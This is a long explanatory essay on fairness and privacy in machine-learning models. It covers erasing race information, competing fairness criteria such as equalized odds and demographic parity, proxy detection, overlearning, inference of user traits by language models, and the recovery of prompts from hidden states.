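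Attempts to remove information about race in other settings have had mixed results. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) switched off internal features associated with race, which had no effect on the output in three of five medical tasks. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced bias in four of the five, the opposite of what happened in hiring. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), the most effective edits to Gemma-2-2B reduced a measure of gender bias by about 24% but the same measure of race bias by only 2.5% to 3.9%. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that information about race and ethnicity is spread across a model's internal units and that different models emphasise different aspects of it, such as geography, language or culture. A single direction would therefore capture only part of this information.

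Removing one bias can increase another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four methods, some of them internal edits, to ten models and found that a method aimed at one kind of bias, such as gender, often affected race, religion or profession as well. Some critics also argue that blindness to such attributes can make decisions less fair, even when the edit works as intended.

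Editing a hiring model may well produce fairer decisions than instructing it would, but no theorem guarantees this outside the data used to fit the edit. For now, an employer would therefore still have to test the edited model's outputs, using matched CVs and the employer's own prompts, and repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the wording of the prompts.

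## The case for letting the model know and governing what it does

Critics of blindness argue that a decision-maker often has to know which group people belong to to treat them fairly. In the loan audit by Coots and colleagues, for example, the blind model overestimated women's risk, while the model that received gender did not. These critics would let a model receive or infer a protected attribute, with rules governing how the attribute affects decisions and how those decisions affect people. Such rules need a definition of fair treatment and a way to tell what a decision depended on.

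### Treating similar people similarly

*Fairness Through Awareness* starts from the principle that two people who are similar in the ways that matter for a task should get similar treatment. Someone first has to define a distance d(x, y) between any two people, from 0 for people who are alike for this purpose to 1 for people who are completely different. The decision-maker then assigns each person x a set of probabilities M(x), one for each possible outcome, subject to the condition

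D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If two loan applicants are at a distance of 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The rule uses probabilities because a sharp cutoff would give opposite answers to nearly identical applicants on either side of it. Within the limit, the lender can choose whichever probabilities cost it least.

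This condition restricts how the lender treats people without restricting what it knows. A lender that has worked out everyone's race still can't use it, or use district as a proxy for it, to treat two people differently if the distance measure rates them as alike.

The measure of how similar two people are can depend on the protected attribute. Some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups, so that a lower score from one of these students counts as similar to a higher score from another student. To make that adjustment, the office has to know which group each student belongs to.

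Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to revision. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they admit that obtaining one is among the hardest parts of their framework. People who disagree about whether a lender discriminates will probably also disagree about which applicants are alike, but they would at least be arguing about a published document.

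### Long hair and short hair

To bring groups' selection rates together, some engineers use the protected attribute during training but withhold it from the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, used simulated hiring data to show how this can go wrong. In the data, women averaged five years of work experience and men eleven. Past hiring had depended only on experience, and candidates with more than about ten years were likely to get the job. The women also had longer hair, which had not affected hiring.

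One such method nearly equalised the hiring rates by giving weight to hair length. Under this rule, several of the best-qualified women, with more than 12 years of experience, lost jobs because their hair was short, while several men with too little experience gained them because theirs was long. As in the example with two districts, training produced a stand-in for the attribute the model couldn't use, though this time the stand-in served an egalitarian goal.

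Hair length is a contrived input, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining columns predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). Even so, the method changed 43 admissions in the test data to rejections, including those of five women whose other characteristics resembled those of male applicants.

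The alternative is to leave the predictions alone and set a separate cutoff for each group. Lipton and colleagues proved that this is the most accurate way to reach any chosen level of equality in selection rates. Once the number to select from each group is fixed, any rule that doesn't choose those with the highest predicted chance of success replaces a stronger candidate with a weaker one. In the admissions data, an uncorrected model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The blind method could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% if accuracy fell by less than 1%.

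To use separate cutoffs, a decision-maker must know each applicant's group and openly treat the groups differently. Lipton and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about when this is illegal, and that it may itself be a form of discrimination in some settings. A US lender that used separate cutoffs would risk a disparate treatment claim.

### Equal approval rates and equal error rates

Demographic parity, which requires a model to approve the same share of each group, is only one possible goal. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a different standard, equalized odds. It requires the model to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay, and the same share of those who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only those who would repay.

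The table compares three ways of deciding on loans for 100 applicants from each group in the earlier lending example, where 90% of group A and 70% of group B repay.

| Rule | Group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 |
| | B | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70 |
| Demographic parity | A | 80 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 80 |
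| | B | 70 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 80 |
| Equalized odds with some errors | A | 72 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 74 |
| | B | 56 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 62 |

Perfect prediction violates demographic parity, which Hardt and colleagues consider a serious flaw in that standard. The parity rule in the table turns away ten people in group A who would have repaid and lends to ten in group B who will default. Parity would allow a lender to pick good borrowers from one group and random people from the other, as long as the totals matched. Equalized odds forbids this and is always satisfied by perfect prediction. It also gives lenders a reason to collect better data, because a lender that predicts poorly for one group can't use its better predictions for the other until it fixes the poor ones.

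The two standards conflict whenever the groups' true rates differ. Suppose that a model approves a share t of repayers and a share f of defaulters in both groups, as equalized odds requires. If a share π of a group repays, the model approves πt + (1 − π)f of that group. The gap between the groups' approval rates is therefore

(π_A − π_B)(t − f),

which is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points, in the last two rows of the table. The gap closes only if the groups repay equally often or if t equals f. In the second case the model approves defaulters as readily as repayers, so its decisions are useless.

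### What complete removal commits an engineer to

This conflict is the basis of an argument against concept erasure. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) consider a model whose representations have the same distribution in every group (*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*). By the data processing inequality, decisions computed from those representations can't depend on the group either, so the model approves the same share of each group. An engineer who removes all information about the group has therefore chosen demographic parity, perhaps without meaning to. That choice rules out equal error rates if the groups' true rates differ and the model predicts better than chance.

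Removal also limits accuracy. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates. The parity rule in the table misclassifies 10% of each group, and these error rates add up to exactly the 20-point difference in repayment. Parikh and colleagues focus mainly on medicine, where true rates often differ. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women than in men, so a model that had to give both sexes the same range of risk scores would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

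Experiments tested the argument in 1,800 runs on five tabular datasets and 60 runs on chest X-rays, where the model had to detect fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart. Some conditions widened the difference in true rates by deleting half or three quarters of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. The experiments compared ordinary training with two kinds of removal, one that matches the groups' representations overall and one that matches them only among people with the same true outcome. The second kind leads to equalized odds instead of demographic parity.

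The following results are for Adult, a dataset of US census records that the model uses to predict whether someone has a high income. The researchers had deleted half the high earners from the group that already had fewer.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Matched overall | Matched within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the best probe for the group | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
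| Equalized-odds gap | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| AUC for predicting income | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Matching the groups overall almost eliminated the parity gap but made the error rates more unequal and the predictions clearly worse. Matching within each outcome cut the equalized-odds gap to 0.08 and reduced accuracy much less.

Results on the other datasets were less uniform. With half the positive cases deleted, overall matching widened the equalized-odds gap in four of the five tabular datasets, most sharply in Dutch census data, where it rose from 0.05 to 0.31. In COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, the gap fell from 0.15 to 0.11. It also fell in both X-ray tasks, from 0.10 to 0.05 and from 0.09 to 0.05, with a loss in AUC of only 0.01. These exceptions are consistent with the theorem, which proves that the two gaps can't both be zero in a useful model but doesn't prove that narrowing one must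 widen the other. An engineer therefore can't predict from the theorem alone whether removal will help or hurt.

No method removed the information completely, and probes for the group still did better than chance in every dataset. Parikh and colleagues suspect that some earlier reports of fairer models after removal depended on the removal being incomplete, because partial removal can improve a model where complete removal would damage it. The argument is weaker against partial edits such as LEACE, which equalises only the groups' averages. It also doesn't count against the hiring edit by Karvonen and Marks, at least in their own test, because matched CVs give both groups identical qualifications, so the two standards agree.

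If a model is certified as free of information about a group in one population, the certificate could be wrong for another. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal true rates and tested them on populations where the rates differed. With overall matching, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19, although the model had not changed. Matching within each outcome kept the equalized-odds gap small throughout.

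None of this supports leaving a model's internals alone. The better method in the Adult test also removed most of what a probe could find. Parikh and colleagues reject the goal of removing all information about the group, but they recommend keeping only as much as accurate and fair prediction requires.

### Why equal error rates are disputed too

A supporter of demographic parity can accept the mathematics and still prefer parity, because equalized odds has its own drawbacks. In the lending table, 72 of the 74 people approved in group A repay (97%), compared with 56 of 62 in group B (90%). Approved applicants in group B are therefore less likely to repay, and the lender earns less from them. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equalized odds may compromise other desirable properties of a score. In the Adult test, matching within each outcome increased the gap between the groups' average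 errors in predicted risk from 0.02 to 0.15.

Equalized odds also assumes the recorded outcome is correct. This is fairly safe for loan repayment but much less so for a manager's past hiring decisions. If a manager rejected good female candidates for years, a model can have equal error rates when measured against those decisions and still repeat the unfair rejections. Demographic parity is more attractive in that case, because the difference in recorded hiring rates is part of the injustice.

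The statistics can't show which case applies. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can produce identical figures for groups, outcomes and predictions even when their causes differ and a model might be fair in one but not the other. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends this criticism to fairness measures in general, arguing that trying to shrink a measured gap without considering its causes and the consequences of the correction can do harm. Anyone who wants rules to govern a model's effects therefore still has to specify which effects matter, and the answer may differ between a hospital and a bank.

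### When "black" is only a colour

A language model may also need to represent race to avoid stereotypes. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B with a version that had gone through alignment, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They wrote 9,232 prompts based on psychological tests of racial bias. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed with a statement, such as that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself.

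Alignment reduced explicit bias, the share of biased answers to the direct questions, from 49.6% to 8.1%, but it increased implicit bias. The base model paired "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time, and the aligned model did so 91.4% of the time. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time.

Sun and colleagues propose an explanation based on the double meaning of "black" and "white". They took the representations of these words from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a neutral question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, representations from the base model favoured neither answer by much, while those from the aligned model favoured colour. Alignment may have taught the model to suppress stereotypes whenever race comes up. If the model treats "black" as a colour, it would not suppress the stereotype, and the old association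 with guilt and weapons would determine its answer.

To test this, the researchers replaced the aligned 8B model's representations of the two words with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white." Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacements in early layers worked best, and those after layer 18 had little or no effect. Training the model on 431 examples that used the words to mean races worked better, lowering implicit bias to about 42%. When this training was limited to the early layers, explicit bias also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%. When it included the later layers, the model failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time, compared with 0.7% before training.

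The experiments give good evidence that representing race can reduce this kind of bias, but weaker evidence for the proposed reason. Nobody observed the suppressing habit directly, and a score of 71.2% is still far from neutral. It is also debatable whether pairing a colour word with "guilty" is racial bias, but Sun and colleagues count any association that people could plausibly take as racial. When they instead used names that clearly signal race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned 70B model scored 38.5%, leaning slightly the other way.

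All of this evidence comes from word associations in one family of models. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, names and colleges already indicated race clearly, and removing the race direction made decisions more equal. The two results are compatible if a model can err both by giving race too little weight and by giving it too much. An employer would need to know which error its model makes before choosing a remedy.

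### What it means to use an attribute

A rule about use needs a definition of use that covers proxies. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, developed one from the case of Target, an American chain of stores that drew criticism in 2012 for predicting from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant and advertising baby products to them. They consider four versions of such a system:

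- The store takes pregnancy status from its pharmacy records.
- It sends the advertisements to people who buy products such as prenatal vitamins and unscented lotion.
- It chooses advertisements using a mix of purchases that has nothing to do with pregnancy, although it could have worked out who was pregnant.
- It picks out pregnant customers by their purchases, but also sends the advertisements to other customers who never look at them.

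All the systems except the third use pregnancy. An auditor who looked only at who received the advertisements would miss that the fourth uses it, because the extra recipients hide the correlation between being pregnant and receiving the advertisements.

Datta and colleagues therefore look for a component inside the program, an intermediate result U, that meets two conditions. It must be strongly associated with the protected fact S, and it must influence the output. They measure association as

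1 − [H(U|S) + H(S|U)] / H(U, S),

where H stands for uncertainty in bits. The result is 0 if U and S are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the chance that the output changes when one person's value of U is replaced by that of another person chosen at random, with everything else kept the same.

In the example with two districts, U is whether an applicant lives in District N. Its association with the group is 0.16, and its influence is 0.5. Half the applicants live in N, so replacing an applicant's district with a randomly drawn one changes the district, and therefore the decision, half the time. A regulator could set limits on both numbers.

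The association has to hold in both directions because a one-way test would rule out almost any model that used a customer's full purchase history, including the third system. The full history predicts pregnancy, so it would count as a proxy even though it can't be predicted from pregnancy.

The definition identifies uses of an attribute, and people judge whether each use is acceptable. In a model that predicted which students would get poor grades, short study time was a proxy for drinking alcohol. Datta and colleagues thought this acceptable because study time obviously matters for grades. They were more worried by a model for advertising contraceptives, trained on an Indonesian survey, in which low education was a proxy for religion. When someone judges a use unacceptable, their software replaces the component acting as the proxy, or part of it, with a constant.

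A system passes this test if it never infers the protected fact, or if the inference doesn't affect its decisions. Datta and colleagues call this simulating ignorance. The standard is weaker than concept erasure but stricter than deleting columns. In one experiment on census data, they removed a column that revealed marital status and retrained the model, which formed a new proxy from age, sex and investment losses.

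Opponents reply that it is hard to verify whether a model uses a protected fact, and the method's requirements support this objection. The auditor needs the program itself, representative data that include the protected fact, and an operator who isn't trying to evade detection. Datta and colleagues ran their software only on simple models, such as decision trees and linear formulas, whose components are easy to list. The method can also miss a large number of weak proxies that matter only in combination, which is how a large neural network might well encode race. Verifying erasure also requires access to a model's internals, so the objection favours restricting outputs more than erasure.

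### Harm, risk and stored knowledge

In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove applies the same idea to privacy law. He argues that nobody can decide how strictly to regulate data from the data alone, and that protection should be proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring them. A shop that infers a pregnancy to choose coupons may hold the same records as an employer that infers it to decide on a promotion. Under Solove's approach, the employer would face much stricter rules, and no court would have to decide how probable the pregnancy must be before a shopping list counts as health data.

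His approach requires regulators to judge harm in advance, which is difficult when the harm depends on circumstances. Even the coupons could do harm if a relative opened the post and learned of the pregnancy.

Stored information can also be misused later. A lender that infers every customer's race to check its own fairness may be sold or hacked, or may change its policy. A rule about use then works only if whoever holds the information obeys it, whereas information that nobody kept can't be misused. Solove's risks include those of collection and transfer, so his approach could limit storage as well. The AI Act similarly requires companies to delete sensitive data once they have corrected a bias. But deletion suits occasional audits better than continuous use, because separate cutoffs require knowing each applicant's group at the moment of decision.

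*Fairness Through Awareness* suggests having a trusted organisation hold the personal data and assign people to categories in a way that satisfies the similarity condition. The lender would see only each person's category. Any decision based on the category alone would also satisfy the condition, so the lender would never need to know anyone's race. People would still have to trust the organisation that holds the data.

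## Does training for a narrow task keep other information out?

In tests on faces, text and medical scans, networks kept a good deal of information that had little to do with their tasks. They did so even though training rewards a network only for correct answers to its task, and each layer has room for only so many numbers. A lender therefore can't assume that a model trained only to predict repayment won't represent race, and may still need a trusted organisation to keep that information from the lender.

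### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov use the term overlearning for when a model trained for one objective also learns to recognise attributes outside that objective. One example was their gender classifier, which learned to recognise race. In another, they trained a similar network on 74,000 photographs of 500 people, again with gender as the only label. It gave the right gender 98.77% of the time. Using the 64 numbers in the network's last layer before the output, a probe identified the right person in 33.65% of photographs, compared with 1.42% for always naming the most common person. Gender alone can't explain this result, because a label with two values can at most double the accuracy of a guess, here to 2.84%.

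They repeated the test with scenes, tweets, reviews and medical records. They also used adversarial training, which they call censoring, to hide the other attribute. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the results after censoring in brackets.

| Training task | Accuracy on the task | Other attribute | Guessing | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | 90.4 (90.2) | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 (53.3) |
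| Gender of a face | 98.8 (97.9) | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 (30.2) |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | 91.4 (90.8) | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 (12.6) |
| Age of a tweet's author | 76.2 (58.0) | Identity of the author | 6.9 | 38.5 (34.3) |
| Rating given in a review | 57.8 (56.8) | Identity of the author | 15.9 | 33.1 (27.3) |
| Mortality risk from medical records | 84.3 (80.2) | Age group | 16.0 | 32.5 (32.0) |

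A classifier can learn to represent race even when its training data includes only one race. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, and probes on these models still distinguished four races with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as when the training data included several races. This is a problem for censoring, which needs examples of the attribute it is meant to hide.

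One likely reason is that different tasks share their early steps. Song and Shmatikov compared a gender classifier with a network trained to recognise race and found that the networks' lower layers learned very similar features early in training. They also suspect that varied data encourages overlearning. A classifier trained on photographs of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of photographs of 50 people.

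The photographs already show race and identity, though, and Garg points out that probes can do well even on networks with random weights. The table is therefore good evidence that narrow training fails to remove such information, but weaker evidence that it taught the network to recognise it. Leaks are a concern even if the training only failed to remove the information.

Censoring removed almost half of the probe's advantage over guessing on race with almost no loss on the gender task, but it barely affected the probe's accuracy on identity. In the tweet model, it lowered performance on the main task by 18 points and the probe's accuracy by only 4. Stronger censoring did not help, and it even made the probe more accurate on race. Song and Shmatikov also partly undid the censoring by training a small network to convert censored representations into the kind an uncensored model would produce,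 which raised the probe's accuracy on race from 53.28% to 59.38%.

Censoring the last layer also leaves the earlier ones available for reuse. Song and Shmatikov kept the early layers of the gender classifier, replaced the later ones, and trained the result on a small set of named faces. The new model recognised people up to 15 percentage points more accurately than one trained from scratch on the same faces. Full-strength censoring of the very first layer prevented this, but it cost the gender task 45 points, which left the classifier no better than guessing. (Later erasure methods offer firmer guarantees than this kind of training.)

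### Sex and identity in brain scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. The networks could do this, often when clinical experts could not. This shows that the images contain information about race, but not that a network trained to find a disease keeps that information, let alone uses it in a diagnosis.

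In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) studied five publicly available encoders that nobody had trained to recognise patients or their sex. The encoders turned each brain scan into a list of 384 to 2,048 numbers. The scans came from two research collections, OASIS-2 with 150 people and MIRIAD with 69, and each person had several scans taken weeks or years apart.

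To test for sex, they trained a predictor on some people's representations and applied it to other people's. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for women and for men, ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 across the encoders and collections. Guessing would give 0.5. To test for identity, they found the most similar other representation for each scan and checked whether it belonged to the same person. With the most revealing encoder, AnatCL, this match was correct for 92% of scans in OASIS-2 and 99% in MIRIAD. Choosing a person at random would be correct about 1% of the time.

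Of the five models, only SAM-Med3D was trained for a narrow task, outlining organs and other structures in medical images. The other four had learned general-purpose representations. SAM-Med3D was by far the least effective for linking scans. Its matches were correct 14% of the time in OASIS-2, compared with 58% to 92% for the others, although they were still correct for more than three quarters of scans in MIRIAD. But sex was decodable from its representations at 0.86 and 0.89, the second-highest figure in each collection. Sex was least decodable from the representations of AnatCL, the most effective model for linking scans.

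Narrow training may therefore have removed much of what distinguishes one patient from another while leaving the difference between the sexes. Bajar and colleagues can't be sure that the training task was the cause, because the encoders also differ in design and scan preparation. Much of the identifying information is anatomical, since 15 standard brain measurements linked 75% of the OASIS-2 scans without any learned representation.

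An attacker who wants to link scans also needs another scan of the same patient, perhaps from a second clinic, whereas predicting sex requires only labelled scans of other people. The European Data Protection Board's July 2026 guidelines on anonymisation count both linking and inference as signs that data are not anonymous, so a hospital can't assume that sharing representations instead of scans makes the data anonymous.

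### What a model can tell about a writer

Language models first learn to predict the next token in all kinds of text, and knowing something about the writer probably helps with that. Companies then use them for narrower jobs, such as planning trips or answering questions about benefits.

Staab, Vero and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) how much such models could already infer. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and had nine models guess eight traits, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time overall, 97.8% for sex and 62.5% for income. In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

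The researchers used a commercial tool to delete places, ages, names and similar details from the comments. GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy, down from about 86%, because slang and local references remained. Refusals offered little protection, since none of the companies' models declined more than 10.7% of the requests.

These accuracies are for comments from forums chosen because people were likely to reveal personal details there. The answers treated as correct were human readers' judgements, and Staab and colleagues counted only those the readers were fairly certain about. The experiment therefore measures how well a model finds clues that a careful person can also find, though the model does it at about a hundredth of the cost.

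Newer work has made such profiles easier to check. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn someone's posts into a network of linked facts, each with a reference to its source post. It infers eight traits with 86.7% accuracy on one benchmark and cites supporting evidence for more than 98% of its predictions. A writer could use the citations to find and reword the few posts that reveal a trait, but an attacker can use the same system to build the profile.

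Staab's and Khan's teams asked for the guesses directly, but Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for them in a model's internal representations. They generated thousands of artificial conversations in which a language model played a user of a given age, gender, education or social class. They added the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or another trait) to each conversation, ran it through Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B, and trained linear probes to predict the trait from the representation of the last token. On new artificial conversations, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. The added words might have prompted the model to make a guess it would not otherwise have made, but probes trained without them were still right 91% to 96% of the time.

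Chen and colleagues then let 19 people chat with the model while a dashboard displayed the probes' results. After six turns, the display was right 78% of the time on average for age, gender and education. Over whole conversations, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Some participants had not known that a chatbot could have an internal model of them, and five found it uncomfortable to see.

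Two studies from 2026 make these results look less impressive. Garg treats the accuracy available from simple features of the input as a floor, and adds a ceiling, which is what the whole input can predict. The useful figure is then

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

the share of the available room that the probe recovers. When Garg applied this approach to the artificial conversations, their wording alone predicted the users' traits about as well as the probes did. That is not surprising, because the instructions for generating the conversations asked that they reflect the trait. The probes are therefore weak evidence that the model works out a profile of its user. They still show that the traits are decodable, which is what matters if someone else obtains the representations.

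Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used more than 34,000 conversations between chatbots and real people who had reported their own traits. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to infer seven traits from single conversations in one of their two collections. The model beat a baseline of always giving the most common answer on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. On ethnicity, it scored 68.4, compared with 73.2 for the baseline. Linear probes on two smaller models generally beat guessing by a small margin in some of the later layers.

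The difference probably comes mostly from the text. Staab and colleagues selected writing that contained clues, and Chen and colleagues first planted clues and then asked people about party outfits and exercise plans, topics that invite such clues. A single conversation about a political controversy may contain almost no clues to the user's age. Neplenbroek and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning mode to save computing costs, so Kimi might do better with it on. Their results give good reason to doubt that a chatbot can profile everyone after one conversation, but they are less reassuring about a service that keeps years of someone's messages.

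### Recovering a prompt from its representations

Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that language models practically never give two different sentences identical representations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for the design that most chatbots use. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* shows that these models are injective with probability one, meaning that any two different prompts get different representations at the last token.

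The proof treats the model's weights as the variable:

1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their representations as a function of the weights. The steps of the computation are smooth enough that this function is what mathematicians call real-analytic.
2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that its volume is zero. The researchers describe one choice of weights that separates the two prompts, so it is not zero everywhere.
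3. Training starts from random weights, which miss a set of zero volume with probability one. Each training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't squash it into a set of zero volume, so the weights still miss that set after any finite number of steps.

Computers round numbers, which could make different representations identical, so the researchers also looked for matches in practice. They compared the representations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of six models and found no two that matched.

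Nikolaou and colleagues then wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt exactly from a model's internal representations. The representation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt can recover the tokens in order. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed representation, fixes that token, and moves on to the second. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the representations in GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, in an average of 28 seconds. It needs the model's weights and the representations at every position in a layer. Recovering a prompt from the last representation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

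The proof doesn't depend on what the training text is about. A language model fine-tuned only to approve or deny loans should therefore remain injective, and its representations would still distinguish an application that mentions Howard University from one that mentions Georgetown. If a prompt contains a clue to someone's race, so do the representations, unless engineers deliberately edit them. The theorem doesn't cover Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier, which takes images and has a different design.

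Information can be present in a model's representations without being easy to read from them. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest of the 100,000 prompts were only 0.001 apart, and a simple probe may not pick up such small differences. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), each prompt ended with a man's or a woman's name, yet a linear probe on the model's averaged representations identified the name's gender with at most 71.7% accuracy, and with 61% to 68% in most layers.

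For privacy, whether information can be recovered in principle may matter more than whether a linear probe can recover it, because an attacker can use a better tool. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that companies storing or transmitting them should have the same data protection duties as they would for the text itself. The argument is strong when someone could obtain both the hidden states and the model's weights.

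### The least-privilege theorem

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that for many tasks no training method can completely fix overlearning. They started from a computer security rule that every program should have only the access it needs for its job. Some researchers had proposed applying this rule to systems split between a phone and a server, so that the representation the phone sends would contain what the task required "and nothing else".

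Even a perfect system of this kind reveals something about other attributes, because the correct answer to the permitted task contains information about them. This is called fundamental leakage. In the earlier lending example, 90% of group A and 70% of group B repay. Someone who learns only whether each applicant repaid, and guesses A for those who did and B for those who did not, will be right about the group for 600 of 1,000 people, compared with 500 without that information. No design can prevent this without giving wrong answers about repayment. Stadler and colleagues found a less obvious case in which labelling photographs as "attractive" or not helped to predict whether the person was a man. Users who agree to reveal one label may not expect to reveal the other.

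The fair question is therefore what a representation reveals beyond the correct answer. Let X be the input, Z the representation, Y the correct label and S any other attribute. Stadler and colleagues measure how useful Z is by how much it improves guesses about the label:

U = log₂ ( accuracy on Y from Z / accuracy on Y from always guessing the most common label ).

They measure the leakage of S by how much Z helps someone who already knows the correct label:

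L(S) = log₂ ( accuracy on S from Z and Y / accuracy on S from Y alone ).

Both formulas assume the best possible guesser, and a value of 1 means that accuracy doubles. By the theorem, if every label is possible for every input, the largest value of L(S) over all attributes S is at least U. So the more useful a representation is for its task, the more it must reveal about something else.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that every label is possible for every photograph, so learning the correct label never rules a photograph out. Stadler and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the most exposed attribute is just as exposed to someone who knows the label as to someone who doesn't. To someone who doesn't know it, the label itself is an exposed attribute with a gain of U, so the worst case must be at least U for both.

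The assumption is reasonable when labels are a matter of opinion, such as whether a face is smiling or attractive. It fails when the input fully determines the label. In that case, a phone could work out the correct label and send only that, which would perfectly meet the least-privilege standard. Whether an applicant will repay is uncertain even given the full application, so the theorem plausibly applies to lending.

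Local differential privacy, a standard privacy method, adds noise to what each person sends so that the message is almost as likely to have come from anyone else. Some researchers had hoped that least-privilege representations would protect people with less loss of accuracy, but Stadler and colleagues proved that both approaches face the same limit on usefulness.

### An attribute nobody would mind revealing

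The theorem doesn't specify which attribute a representation must reveal, and that attribute can be very odd. Suppose half of all photographed faces appear to be smiling, and the recorded label matches that appearance 90% of the time. The phone sends a single bit recording whether the face appears to be smiling. The company can then predict the label with 90% accuracy instead of 50%, or 1.8 times as well.

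One attribute that this bit exposes is a numbered tag assigned to each photograph. The tag is 10 if the look of the face disagrees with the label, which happens 10% of the time, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 9. All ten tags are equally common whatever the label, so someone who knows only the label guesses the tag correctly 10% of the time. Someone who also has the bit knows when look and label disagree. They are right in all of those cases and in one-ninth of the other 90%, which adds another 10%. Their accuracy is therefore 20%, twice as high, and more than the factor of 1.8 that the theorem requires.

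Nobody would object to revealing such a tag. The theorem therefore rules out a promise to reveal nothing beyond the task, but it leaves open whether a particular system can hide race or any other attribute on a short list. Stadler and colleagues say that limiting the definition to attributes an attacker can identify efficiently might allow a better trade-off, but would need a different proof.

### Censoring one of twelve face attributes

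Experiments can show whether the exposed attributes are ones people care about. Stadler and colleagues used 13,143 face photographs labelled for many attributes, and chose twelve of those attributes. They trained a network to predict one attribute, then gave an attacker that attribute's correct label and the network's last-layer representation, and measured how well the attacker could predict each of the other eleven. They did this for every pair and repeated each test five times.

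For every task, the leak of at least one other attribute was larger than the network's gain on the task itself. A network trained to detect smiles helped the attacker tell whether the person was white. One trained to detect oval faces revealed a lot about gender. Discrimination law protects attributes such as race and gender, so the leaks were not limited to contrived cases like the numbered tags.

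For each task, the researchers then trained the network to hide the attribute that leaked most. They used gradient reversal, a form of adversarial training that reverses the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder. Leakage of that attribute fell, but in every experiment the attacker could find another attribute whose leakage exceeded the network's gain on its task, which Stadler and colleagues call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

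They found a similar pattern in census records, where the task was to predict income. After censoring by a different method, two of the four attributes they tested (age, education, race and sex) still leaked by more than the network's improvement over guessing on income. The size of these leaks is harder to judge, because if the network predicts income only slightly better than guessing, an attribute can leak by more than that without revealing much about anyone.

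## Can hidden information escape through permitted answers?

The attackers in these experiments had access to a network's representations. Someone who sees only the network's answers gets much less information. The amount depends first on how many different answers the system can give.

### Counting bits

A system that picks from a list of k labels can pass on at most log₂ k bits with each answer, or about 3.3 bits if there are ten labels. Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits. Ten such answers could therefore be enough in principle, because they can form ten billion different sequences, which is more than the number of people alive.

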